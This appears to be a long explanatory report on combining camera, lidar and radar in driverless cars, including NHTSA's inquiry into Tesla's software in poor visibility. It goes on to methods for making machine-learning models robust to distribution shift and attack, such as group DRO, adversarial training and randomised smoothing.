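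This is the main argument for combining sensors that work on different physical principles. A low sun can blind two cameras behind the same windscreen, but it doesn't affect radar. Sensors that work on different principles can still fail together, though. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes Stanley, the Stanford car that won a 132-mile desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005. When dust from another vehicle obscured both its camera and its lidar, its radar could still register metal obstacles. By contrast, Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, showed a Phoenix dust storm in which the camera image was almost useless but the lidar data clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. So β depends on the dust and on the sensors, and an engineer who takes a single figure from a handbook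 may be badly wrong.

The arithmetic also assumes that someone finds and repairs a failed sensor within the hour. If a fault goes unnoticed for 100 hours on average, each sensor is not working about 9% of the time. Both are then down for about one hour in 120, even if their failures are fully independent.

These calculations don't apply to spoofing, because an attacker who can fool both sensors will fool them at the same time. Using different types of sensors still makes the attack harder, since the attacker needs more equipment and has to make the false signals agree.

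### Combining the readings

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one description of the scene, and early fusion does this before the system looks for objects. For example, a car's camera and lidar may both have a cyclist in view at dusk. The software uses the sensors' positions on the car to calculate which camera pixel each laser reflection belongs to, then attaches the measured distance to that pixel. A single neural network searches the combined image. A dim shape and a few reflections may together be enough to detect the cyclist when neither would be enough alone. However, the sensors become dependent on each other. If a knock moves the camera, the software attaches distances to the wrong pixels, and if the lidar stops, the network receives input unlike its training data.

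In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software combines the finished lists of objects. If one sensor fails, the other lists remain intact, but a cyclist too faint for any single detector goes undetected. Late fusion also needs a rule for when detectors disagree. Suppose each of two detectors misses 10% of cyclists and raises a false alarm in 2% of empty scenes, independently of the other. If the car accepts any cyclist that either detector reports, it misses 1% of cyclists but has false alarms in about 4% of empty scenes. If it requires both detectors to agree, false alarms fall to 0.04%, but it misses 19% of cyclists.

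Many current designs fall between the two. A separate network processes each sensor's data, and another merges the results into a shared overhead map of the scene. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) notes that this works well in ideal conditions but deteriorates substantially when camera or lidar data are missing or corrupted. Waymo's cars also process data from each type of sensor separately before merging the results, according to Electrek.

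A fusion system does better if it gives each sensor a weight that matches its current reliability. For two measurements of the same distance, x₁ and x₂, with typical errors e₁ and e₂, the standard formula is

combined distance = (x₁/e₁² + x₂/e₂²) ÷ (1/e₁² + 1/e₂²)

Suppose that in fog a camera places a truck at 50 metres with a typical error of 5 metres, and radar places it at 42 metres with a typical error of 1 metre. Weighting each reading by its accuracy gives a combined estimate of 42.3 metres, so the camera has little effect. If the software still used the camera's clear-weather error of 1 metre, the estimate would be 46 metres, which is worse than using the radar alone. The benefit of combining sensors depends on having an accurate estimate of each one's current error.

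The formula doesn't help when one sensor detects a truck and the other shows an empty road. For such cases, *SARFusion* (2026) estimates how reliable the sensors are for the scene as a whole, combines that estimate with the evidence around each possible object, and chooses camera data, lidar data or both for that object. Choosing separately for each object makes sense because low sun may ruin one half of an image and leave the other half usable.

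### Detecting a degraded sensor

The simplest checks track the sensor's temperature, its voltage, and whether frames arrive on time. Slightly more complex checks measure basic statistics of the data. A rising share of pure white pixels suggests glare, a drop in the number of laser reflections suggests a blocked lidar, and a dark patch that never moves is probably dirt.

Other checks compare the data with something known. A car can check whether lamp posts appear where its map places them. Hospital staff regularly scan a phantom, an object of known shape and density, and if its measurements change, the scanner has changed. This can catch some changes that no one could spot in a patient's images, because the correct measurements for a patient are unknown.

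A system can also detect errors by comparing its sensors. If the lidar data contain a wall and the camera image doesn't, something is wrong, though two sensors alone aren't enough to establish which one is at fault. A camera-only system has fewer checks of this kind. It can compare its cameras where their views overlap, but fog affects all of them, so it has to judge visibility from the same images that the fog has degraded.

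Developers can train a network to do that, and this detector needs its own target. NHTSA's letter to Tesla is a good model for one. In it, NHTSA asks how often Tesla's detectors were right and wrong, and where the thresholds lie. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured area once it comes into view, and how long the driver then waits for an alert. At 65 mph, a car travels 29 metres during each second of delay.

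False alarms are the main difficulty because bad visibility is rare. Suppose it affects one minute of driving in 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but gives a false alarm in 1% of clear ones. About 91% of its alarms would be false, and drivers would soon stop taking them seriously. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more real fog.

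### Experiments with corrupted data

Researchers usually measure how degraded inputs affect perception by corrupting recorded data with software and running the same detector on the original and corrupted versions. The method goes back to ImageNet-C, a 2019 benchmark of artificially corrupted photographs. Autonomous-driving researchers now apply it to camera and lidar recordings of streets.

*MambaFusion* (2026) tested a camera-and-lidar detector on one such benchmark, nuScenes-C, which has 20 types of corruption, including weather, sensor noise and motion blur. The score was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects present with fewer false detections. During training, the developers randomly withheld sensor data with a probability of 15% so that the network would learn to work without it. The detector scored 74.9 on clean data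 and an average of 68.5 on corrupted data, a relative loss of 8.55%. RoboFusion, another detector, had nearly the same relative loss, 8.58%, but scored 4.6 points lower on the corrupted data. A target that limited only relative loss would not distinguish between the two. BEVFusion and TransFusion scored 7.2 and 9.7 points lower than MambaFusion on corrupted data.

MambaFusion's reported weakness was snow, where it scored 1.9 points lower than a competitor. A buyer in a snowy city should ask for the snow results and ignore the average.

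Other papers have tried to add robustness to existing detectors. *SB-BEVFusion* put a new fusion module into BEVFusion and tested it on the MultiCorrupt dataset, with camera or lidar data missing or corrupted. The modified detector substantially outperformed earlier designs that merge data from both sensors into a shared map. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) addresses sensors that send bad data rather than none. It adds small modules that repair the data before fusion and leaves the rest of the detector unchanged. This improved robustness on two driving datasets. The approach is attractive for an operator that has already spent a lot on its detector, but the operator would still have to repeat its safety tests because the old parts now receive different inputs.

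These results probably overstate how robust the systems are. *SARFusion* notes that many robust methods focus on corruptions chosen in advance, and a storm may produce one that wasn't included. Storms also cause several problems at once. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) handles corruption of the camera, the lidar or both, but leaves several simultaneous types of corruption to future work. The experiments also focus on cameras and lidar, so they provide little evidence about the value of radar, which works best in fog. And a good detection score doesn't show whether the system could identify deteriorated data.

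### Cameras alone or mixed sensors

Tesla's driving software, Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras alone, while Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar. Both companies run robotaxis, so which approach is good enough is now a practical question.

Miller recounts the case that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, made in 2019 for using cameras without lidar. Karpathy argued that people drive with two eyes and a brain, so visual information must be enough. He added that roads are designed for vision, with signs, lane markings and traffic lights that a laser can't read. He called lidar a crutch that gives a false sense of progress, because a car that uses it still has to understand images.

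The rest of Tesla's case is about scale. In 2019, according to Miller, a Waymo may have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to the price of a car. Cheap hardware goes into more cars, and more cars encounter more rare events that a network can learn from. By then, Tesla had collected over a billion miles of data and Waymo about 10 million. One could also argue that a system slightly better than human drivers, installed in millions of cars, might prevent more deaths than an excellent one in a few thousand.

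Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that extra sensors do harm. In a post quoted by Electrek (2025), he asked "which one wins?" if lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras. He said that Tesla had turned off its cars' radar to make them safer. Tesla's engineers had reportedly tried to persuade him to keep it.

In making the case for Waymo, Dolgov accepts the point about eyes. In his 2026 talk, he said that cameras were a reasonable choice for a product that assists a driver or roughly matches one. For a car that must be far safer than people, he argued, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early". Each extra nine of reliability, say from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much effort as the last, so fast early progress is a poor predictor of how reliable a technology will become. He also described people climbing over a barrier onto a road at night, and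 a branch that got stuck on a Waymo where the wipers couldn't remove it. Software can't recover what a covered lens doesn't record, but the car was able to drive back to the depot using its other sensors.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) quotes Dolgov conceding that more sensors also mean more complexity. But the cost is falling. Boss, the car that won a 2007 race in a mock city, carried more than $250,000 worth of sensors, according to Miller. Electrek reports that Waymo's latest cars have 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, 42% fewer sensors than the previous generation.

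The answer to Musk's question is to use both sensors and give more weight to whichever is more reliable at that moment. His worry is reasonable when the weights are wrong, as in the example of the truck in fog. But switching off the radar only removes the conflicting reading, and the camera may still be wrong.

A second sensor doesn't guarantee safety either. In two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, Tesla's software failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky. Miller cites the crashes as evidence of the limits of vision, but those cars would also have had radar, which Tesla only began to abandon in mid-2021. The crashes are better evidence that a good sensor may not help if the software combines its data poorly with data from other sensors.

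Much of the dispute is about what standard driverless cars should meet. The argument from eyesight is persuasive if they need only match a careful and competent human driver, provided that they slow down in fog and glare as a careful person would. It is much less persuasive if they must be many times safer than people, or keep to normal speeds in poor visibility. For driverless cars in wide public use, mixed sensors look like the better choice on present evidence, mainly because a smaller share of their failures has a common cause. Camera-only cars might still be good enough in a narrower operating domain.

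Road statistics can't yet settle the matter. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo executive, told Fortune (2025) that the lack of comparable safety metrics rules out a statistical comparison between Waymo's system and others. There is also far less data on Tesla, which had confirmed 380,000 driverless miles by August 2026, against Waymo's 220 million, according to Electrek.

### The inquiry into Tesla's software

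Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) behaves in poor visibility. The investigation began with four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian in Arizona in November 2023. In March 2026 it moved to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, with one death and one injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

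NHTSA found that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the software either did not detect the conditions that impaired its cameras or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began improving its detection of poor visibility on 28 June 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

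NHTSA alleges that FSD fails to notice bad visibility and warn the driver in time. It has not alleged that the cars need radar, and Tesla could in principle correct the defect with cameras alone. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not establish that the crash rate is low. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and calculating a rate would require the number of miles that FSD drove in fog or glare. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but those figures would not separate out the miles driven in such conditions.

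In the same letter, NHTSA asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of what a camera-only system can't do, but the letter doesn't describe the contents, and the title alone proves little. NHTSA also asks about "photon counting", a technique that Tesla said in April 2025 had eliminated the problem of glare, and about why a 2024 update changed the warning for degraded driving from red to yellow and removed its chime. Drivers can more easily miss a quieter warning, though it may annoy them less when it is a false alarm.

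NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline to 23 September for eight of its answers, including those on the radar document and photon counting. The inquiry was still open in early December 2026, and NHTSA had not announced a recall as a result.

Tesla has begun to remove the driver whom FSD is supposed to warn. On 3 September it put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). These cars have no steering wheel or pedals, and Miller says the design has eight cameras and no lidar or radar. If fog blocks the cameras' view, the passenger cannot take over, so the car has to detect the problem early enough to respond by itself.

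## Training models for conditions that differ from their data

A Cybercab can recognise fog only if its training prepared it to, and fog makes up a small part of any record of past driving. Ordinary training makes a model as good as possible on average over past data:

minimise over θ: (1/n) × sum over i of loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the model f, often billions of them. Each xᵢ is one of n past inputs, yᵢ is its correct answer, and the loss is a penalty for error. Minimising the average loss over these inputs is called empirical risk minimisation. If one frame in 1,000 is foggy and errors are equally common in all weather, doubling the errors in fog raises the average by only 0.1%, so training does little to prevent them.

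### How ordinary training permits shortcuts

The formula also does not account for why an answer is right. Jarvis's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (2026) gives the example of a system that was trained on few images of cows on beaches and labels one as an orca because of the background. Analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* reports a more serious mistake of this kind. A model for examining tissue samples classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the sample came from a hospital that had sent almost only healthy ones. The model had learned to use the traces that a hospital's stains and scanner leave in its images.

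A hypothetical example shows why training can produce a model that relies on a shortcut. Hospital A supplies 1,000 slides, 950 of them healthy, and hospital B supplies 1,000, 950 of them malignant. A model that identifies only the hospital, and labels every slide from A healthy and every slide from B malignant, is right 95% of the time. If a model that examines the tissue is right 92% of the time, ordinary training favours the first model, although it misses every malignant slide from hospital A and is useless at a third hospital. Real networks usually use both kinds of evidence, which makes the shortcut harder to notice.

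Waterbirds, a standard test of this problem, contains photographs of land and water birds whose backgrounds usually match the bird. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports that ordinary training gives 57.3% accuracy on the worst-performing group. The trained model classifies the typical photographs by a shared rule but fits the exceptions one at a time, so a small disturbance changes its answers far more often on the exceptions than on the typical photographs. Kumar used this difference to find the exceptions automatically and gave them more weight in a new round of training, which raised worst-group accuracy to 80.8%. With the true group labels, worst-group accuracy was 85.8%.

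### Three kinds of shift

The right remedy depends on which part of the data has changed. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, label shift and concept shift.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input does not. For example, a hospital's patients may become older on average while the same symptoms still indicate the same diseases. Developers can correct for this by giving each training example a weight of p_new(x) ÷ p_old(x), which is how common such inputs are now compared with before. If patients over 80 were 5% of the training data and are 20% of current patients, each of their records counts four times. This fails if the training data had no patients over 80, since there is nothing to weight, and works poorly if it had only a handful.

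Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, when cases of each outcome look the same as before. During a flu epidemic, flu patients have their usual symptoms but there are more of them. A program can correct its probabilities without any retraining:

new odds = old odds × (new odds of flu among all patients ÷ old odds of flu among all patients)

If the share of patients with flu rises from 10% to 30%, a patient the program would have given a 50% chance of flu now has a 79% chance. A program that keeps the old estimate will miss many cases.

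In concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes. Sudden loss of smell was weak evidence of a dangerous infection before 2020 but strong evidence during the Covid pandemic. Language models have the same difficulty with new laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists these among the shifts that language models encounter, along with new dialects, software tools and styles of attack. When a tax rule changes, the same question has a new correct answer, and training on more old data only reinforces the outdated one. The model needs new examples or access to the current rule.

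Several shifts often occur together. A new scanner changes the images, and if the hospital that buys it also treats more severe cases, the outcomes change too. The training methods below mostly address changes in the inputs or in the mix of groups, and none can prepare a model for a new law.

### Broader data and augmentation

The most direct method is to train on more varied data. Developers can collect it from more hospitals, cities or seasons, or create it by augmentation, which means altering existing examples while keeping their correct answers. The training formula becomes

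minimise over θ: average over i and t of loss(f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

where t is a random alteration such as blur, a crop or a change of colour. At each step, the software picks an example, alters it and adjusts the model to give the original answer. The extra cost is modest for artificial changes and high for real data, because someone has to collect and label it. Augmentation does harm when the alteration changes the correct answer. Mirroring a scan, for example, turns a tumour in the left lung into one in the right.

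Training a model on a known change can make it much more accurate under that change. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) further trained (fine-tuned) a large vision model on photographs with six artificial distortions. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 45.2% to 80.6% when the distortion rebuilt the image out of small pictures, and from 51.2% to 93.6% when it cut the image into bent vertical lines. Accuracy on undistorted photographs fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Developers should usually train on a change listed in a robustness target if they can simulate it, and keep some other changes back for the test.

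Varied training data helps less with kinds of change that the data doesn't include. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained a detector of machine-written text on nine kinds of writing and tested it on a tenth. The detector fell well short of its usual accuracy in all ten versions of this experiment. Training on several collections of text together improved the results on new collections, but they were still far below the results on familiar ones.

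Paired data, which show the same thing under different conditions, can do more. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used slices of 46 kinds of human tissue, prepared with 13 stains and scanned by seven scanners. Its method, SPECTRA, trains a model to match a small tile of tissue under one combination of stain and scanner to the same spot among 900 tiles. Those tiles all share another combination, so recognising the stain or scanner doesn't help. SPECTRA added less than 5% to each model's parameters, and the selected versions needed only 100 to 200 training steps.

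The main test was PathoROB, a benchmark from *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026). It examines which images a model represents as similar:

robustness index = SO ÷ (SO + OS)

SO counts similar pairs with the same tissue class from different hospitals, and OS counts similar pairs with different classes from the same hospital. The index approaches 1 when the hospital has no effect on the model. SPECTRA raised the index of all seven models tested, from 0.470 to 0.836 for the weakest and from 0.861 to 0.909 for the strongest. The developers used PathoROB scores to decide when to stop training, which probably inflates those figures. But every model also improved its average performance on 38 cancer classification tasks that were not used in that decision. Several models' stated confidence became a less accurate guide to how likely they were to be right.

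There are also many general algorithms for domain generalisation, which means learning from several sites in a way that carries over to a new one, but their record is poor. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* notes that none could significantly outperform ordinary training when developers had tuned it well and used modern networks and augmentation. Recent results are similar. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) compared one such method with ordinary training on four benchmarks, in a study of 384 training runs. The method scored 0.8 to 3 points lower on each benchmark, though the differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a method called ERM++ beat ordinary training in 53% of runs, but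 its average gain was zero.

SPECTRA may do better because its pairs, unlike ordinary training data, indicate which differences between images are unrelated to disease. A new algorithm applied to ordinary data does not add that information. Developers should therefore start with ordinary training on varied data, and spend money on pairs before spending it on new algorithms.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

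In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), developers list a set U of distributions that the model might encounter, and training minimises the expected loss under the worst of them:

minimise over θ: max over Q in U of E_Q[loss(f(x), y)]

E_Q means the average when the data come from distribution Q. This is a version of the robust optimisation in Dietterich's list, where the size of U is the opponent's budget.

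A simple version of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to minimize its loss under the worst reweighting of the training data in which no example counts more than twice its normal share. That reweighting doubles the weight of the half with the highest losses and ignores the rest. If four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the ordinary average is 0.3, but DRO uses 0.5, the average of the two highest. Training alternates between finding the worst weights for the current model and adjusting the model to reduce its loss under those weights.

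The main difficulty is choosing U. If it is too small, the real change lies outside it, and if it is too large, the model becomes needlessly cautious. Wrongly labelled examples also tend to have high losses, so the method can give them the most weight. Reweighting can't create missing data either, so a scanner that appears nowhere in the training set has no weight under any Q in this U.

Group DRO limits the possibilities to known groups:

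minimise over θ: max over g of E_g[loss(f(x), y)]

E_g is the average within group g. The method thus trains directly for worst-group performance, which the second section used as a measure. Researchers often define a group as a combination of an irrelevant attribute and a correct answer, as *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) does. In Waterbirds, for example, one of the four groups is water birds on land.

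For example, a training set might contain 950 patients from group A and 50 from group B. One model has a loss of 0.10 for A and 0.90 for B, and another has 0.16 and 0.30. Ordinary training minimizes average loss, so it favors the first model, which averages 0.14 against the second's 0.167. Training with group DRO results in the second model because it minimizes the loss of the worst group, which is 0.30 instead of 0.90.

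The software keeps a weight for each group. After each step, it multiplies the weight by e^(η × the group's current loss), where η sets the speed, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the weights start equal, η is 1 and the losses are those of the first model, one update changes the weights to 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B. The model then learns mostly from B until B's loss falls. This method takes little more computing than ordinary training, but someone has to record each patient's group.

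Group DRO works badly when a group is tiny. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), some groups had as few as two examples in the validation set, the data that developers use to choose between versions of a model. A version could be chosen because it got both right by luck, then do much worse on new data. The study also found that Group DRO reduced confidence or accuracy for majority groups. Kumar notes that once a large network has fitted its training data, loss no longer distinguishes the exceptions from the typical cases. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so Group DRO can't use it to determine which groups to weight more heavily. Developers have to stop training early or penalise complexity to prevent this.

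### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a model for someone who alters its inputs on purpose. It places an attack inside the ordinary fit:

minimise over θ: average over i of [max over δ with size(δ) ≤ ε of loss(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)]

Here δ is the attacker's change to an input, and ε is the largest change allowed. For images, ε is commonly 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale used for each colour value, a change that people can hardly see.

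The inner attack starts with an image and calculates which direction of change in each colour value would raise the loss. It moves every value a small step α in that direction, then cuts back any value that has moved too far. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives this step as

x ← clip(x + α × sign(gradient of the loss at x))

Adversarial training alters an image repeatedly, perhaps ten times, to increase the model's error, then adjusts the model to classify the altered image correctly. Each alteration takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten alterations takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

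A large developer might do adversarial training once and let customers adapt the robust model to their own tasks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that robustness can carry over to new tasks in this way for a much simplified relative of today's language models. The proof does not cover full-sized language models.

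RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures progress with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An attack designed for one model might find more failures, so the scores are upper limits on robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 of RobustBench's robust models with ordinary models in four tests. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small images in ten and a hundred classes, while ImageNet contains larger photographs in a thousand classes.

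| Test and allowed change | Most robust model, unaltered images | Same model under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps per colour value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps per colour value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4 steps per colour value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

These were still the leading results in July 2026, although the newest entry dates from 2024. In the first test, the 2020 and 2021 models used in the *Auto-ART* (2026) experiments reached about 66%. The best score is now about nine points higher, but an attacker still succeeds with a quarter of the images from a ten-class problem.

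The protection is also narrow. *Auto-ART* measured the size of a change in several ways, took the worst result, and found an average gap of 23.5 points in ten robust models. A model trained against faint changes to every pixel may have no defence against a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels a lot and leaves the rest as they were.

### Randomised smoothing

A model that survives every attack in a test may still fail against a new one. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019, provides a mathematical guarantee for each input. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If p is the share of noisy copies that produce the winning answer, and p is above one half, then no change to the image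 smaller than the radius R can alter the result:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The guarantee holds because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and most of the old cloud overlaps with the new one. In the worst case, a change of size d lowers the winning share from p to

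Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

With the same σ and p, a change of size 0.3 can lower the share from 90% to no less than 75%, so the same answer still wins. The bound falls to 50% at d = R, and the guarantee does not cover larger changes.

No one can measure p exactly, so the software uses a cautious lower estimate. If all 100 copies agree, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.75. If all 100,000 agree, the radius is about 1.9, but a car that classifies ten frames a second would need to run the network a million times a second to check that many copies. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also obscures the image, which lowers p and causes more mistakes. Developers normally train the model on noisy images to limit this loss.

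A certificate of this kind covers much less than one might expect from its name. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each colour value, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values. Brightening each of them by 1/255 is invisible, yet the total change is 1.52, well outside a radius of 0.64. Fog, a rotated camera or a new scanner causes far larger changes.

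The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a smoothed model's answer could be certified even if it classified a malignant slide as healthy. Developers should therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with at least the stated radius. This figure applies only to the images tested, and the model may have smaller radii or give wrong answers on a new hospital's images.

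### Whether scale makes special methods unnecessary

Many developers now start from a foundation model trained on a very large and varied dataset. Arguably, such training already includes most of the conditions a system will meet, so special methods add little.

The best evidence for this comes from Li and colleagues, who tested 58 vision models and 19 people on six distortions designed to be rare even in collections of images from the whole web. The best models matched the best people on three distortions and did much better on the other three, including one that covered the object with geometric shapes. Only a few years earlier, people had easily outperformed models on unfamiliar distortions. The comparison is limited because participants saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 broad classes, but it is strong evidence against the older view that networks fail whenever an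 image looks strange.

Li and colleagues also point out that blur, noise and similar corruptions are common in web images. Models may therefore score well on ImageNet-C, the benchmark of corrupted photographs, only because their training data already included those corruptions. This coverage still helps people building products, because it leaves them fewer conditions to worry about. It helps less in a hospital, where the relevant conditions may never have appeared on the web.

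*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises the PathoROB results for 20 pathology foundation models. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.69, but none was fully robust. Even standardising the stains and correcting the models' internal representations did not eliminate the loss of performance between hospitals. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes H0-mini, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, which was more robust to differences in stains and scanners than larger models were.

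Larger general-purpose models are not always more robust. *OODBench* (2026) compared two sizes of Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, on sets of difficult, unfamiliar images. On two collections of street scenes, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 64.0% and 81.2%, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 57.6% and 75.4%. On another collection, the larger version did slightly better. These models date from 2024, so the result may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

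*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) looked for the same effect in 19 models from four families, testing each on 29,386 questions. Larger models usually did better overall, but the paper found 375 cases in which a larger model did worse than a smaller one from the same family on one type of question, in several cases by more than 20 points. With so many comparisons, some reversals will occur by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the 13 that appeared in more than one family.

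Model size alone seems to offer no protection against deliberate attacks. *Dithering Defense* (2026) attacked three sizes of DINOv2, a vision model, on the task of finding matching photographs. The retrieval score fell below 1.6% for every size, from 21 million to 300 million parameters. With a defence that reduces each image to a few colour levels, the larger versions did better than the small one, with or without an attack.

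So the claim is roughly right for common distortions but wrong for attacks. For a specialised shift such as a new scanner, scale provides a better starting point, but SPECTRA improved all seven pathology models, which shows that targeted training that takes little compute can still add a good deal. The match between the pretraining data and the eventual use also matters. In the smartphone study, pretraining on data similar to the task's raised accuracy by 1.9 points in one setting, while pretraining on a different collection made one model worse.

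### Whether familiar accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

A buyer usually knows how well each model does on familiar data, and would like to assume that the best one will also be best on new data. Earlier research supported this assumption, finding that across many models, accuracy on new data tended to rise in step with accuracy on familiar data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that a positive correlation between accuracy on familiar and new data can hide a negative one within the new data. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth collection. The correlation between accuracy on the familiar and new X-rays was 0.86. They then searched for images on which this pattern failed and found a set of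 55,000, or 77% of the new data, where the correlation was −0.60. Models that were more accurate on the familiar X-rays tended to be less accurate on this set. Patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs were more common in this set.

Searching 71,433 images for a pattern could turn one up by chance, so the researchers chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. Random sets of images kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the effect. The size of the selected set varied widely between tasks, and was only 6% of the data for sketches of everyday objects.

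A negative correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy patients lose or which patients lose it. Suppose model A scores 70% on the 77% of images in such a set and 50% on the others, while model B scores 69% and 90%. B is worse for most patients, but only by one point, and its overall accuracy is 74% against A's 65%. Most hospitals should still buy B, but they should first find out how large the loss is and which patients would bear it.

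A model's accuracy on one kind of unfamiliar data doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other collections of sentences. A model with 30 billion parameters scored 96.1% on familiar data, 86.0% on one new collection and 49.7% on another, where guessing would score 50%. Once the researchers controlled for accuracy on familiar data, better results on one new collection sometimes went with better results on another and sometimes with worse. The pattern depended on the model and didn't become clearer with size. The study covered a single task and used at most 128 training examples, so it is a reason to be wary of relying on one test but doesn't establish a general law.

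Accuracy on familiar data is a reasonable way to shortlist models, but a poor way to choose between models with similar scores. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models whose accuracy differed by no more than 1%. In each pair, the model whose reasoning steps better matched the images lost 4–7% less accuracy when the data shifted.

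### When robustness costs accuracy

Robust models are often less accurate under ordinary conditions. Mathematicians have proved that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable in some cases, but in others it may result only from limits in current data and training.

In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues gave the best-known proof that high accuracy on ordinary inputs can conflict with robustness to attack. In one example, a program must predict whether a label is +1 or −1. It has one strong clue, also +1 or −1, that matches the label 90% of the time, and 10,000 weak clues, each equal to 0.05 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak clue is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 almost always has the same sign as the label. An attacker who can shift each clue by 0.1 can reverse the sign of that average but not of the strong clue. A program that uses only the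 strong clue is therefore right 90% of the time with or without an attack. The proof implies that any program that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs will be right at most 9% of the time under attack.

More data can't help here, because the result holds even for someone who knows the exact distribution. The paper on linear transformers similarly proves that adversarial pretraining can reduce ordinary accuracy in its simplified models, even with unlimited data.

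The proof that accuracy and robustness trade off doesn't apply when the classes are far enough apart. If an attacker can change an image by at most ε, and any two images from different classes differ by more than 2ε, an altered image is closer to its original than to any image of another class. A program that knew every possible image could then be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust by giving each input the label of the nearest image. In this case the trade-off comes from incomplete data and imperfect training, and enough data would in principle remove it. Photographs are probably close to this case, since people can still recognise a cat after every colour value has changed by 8 steps.

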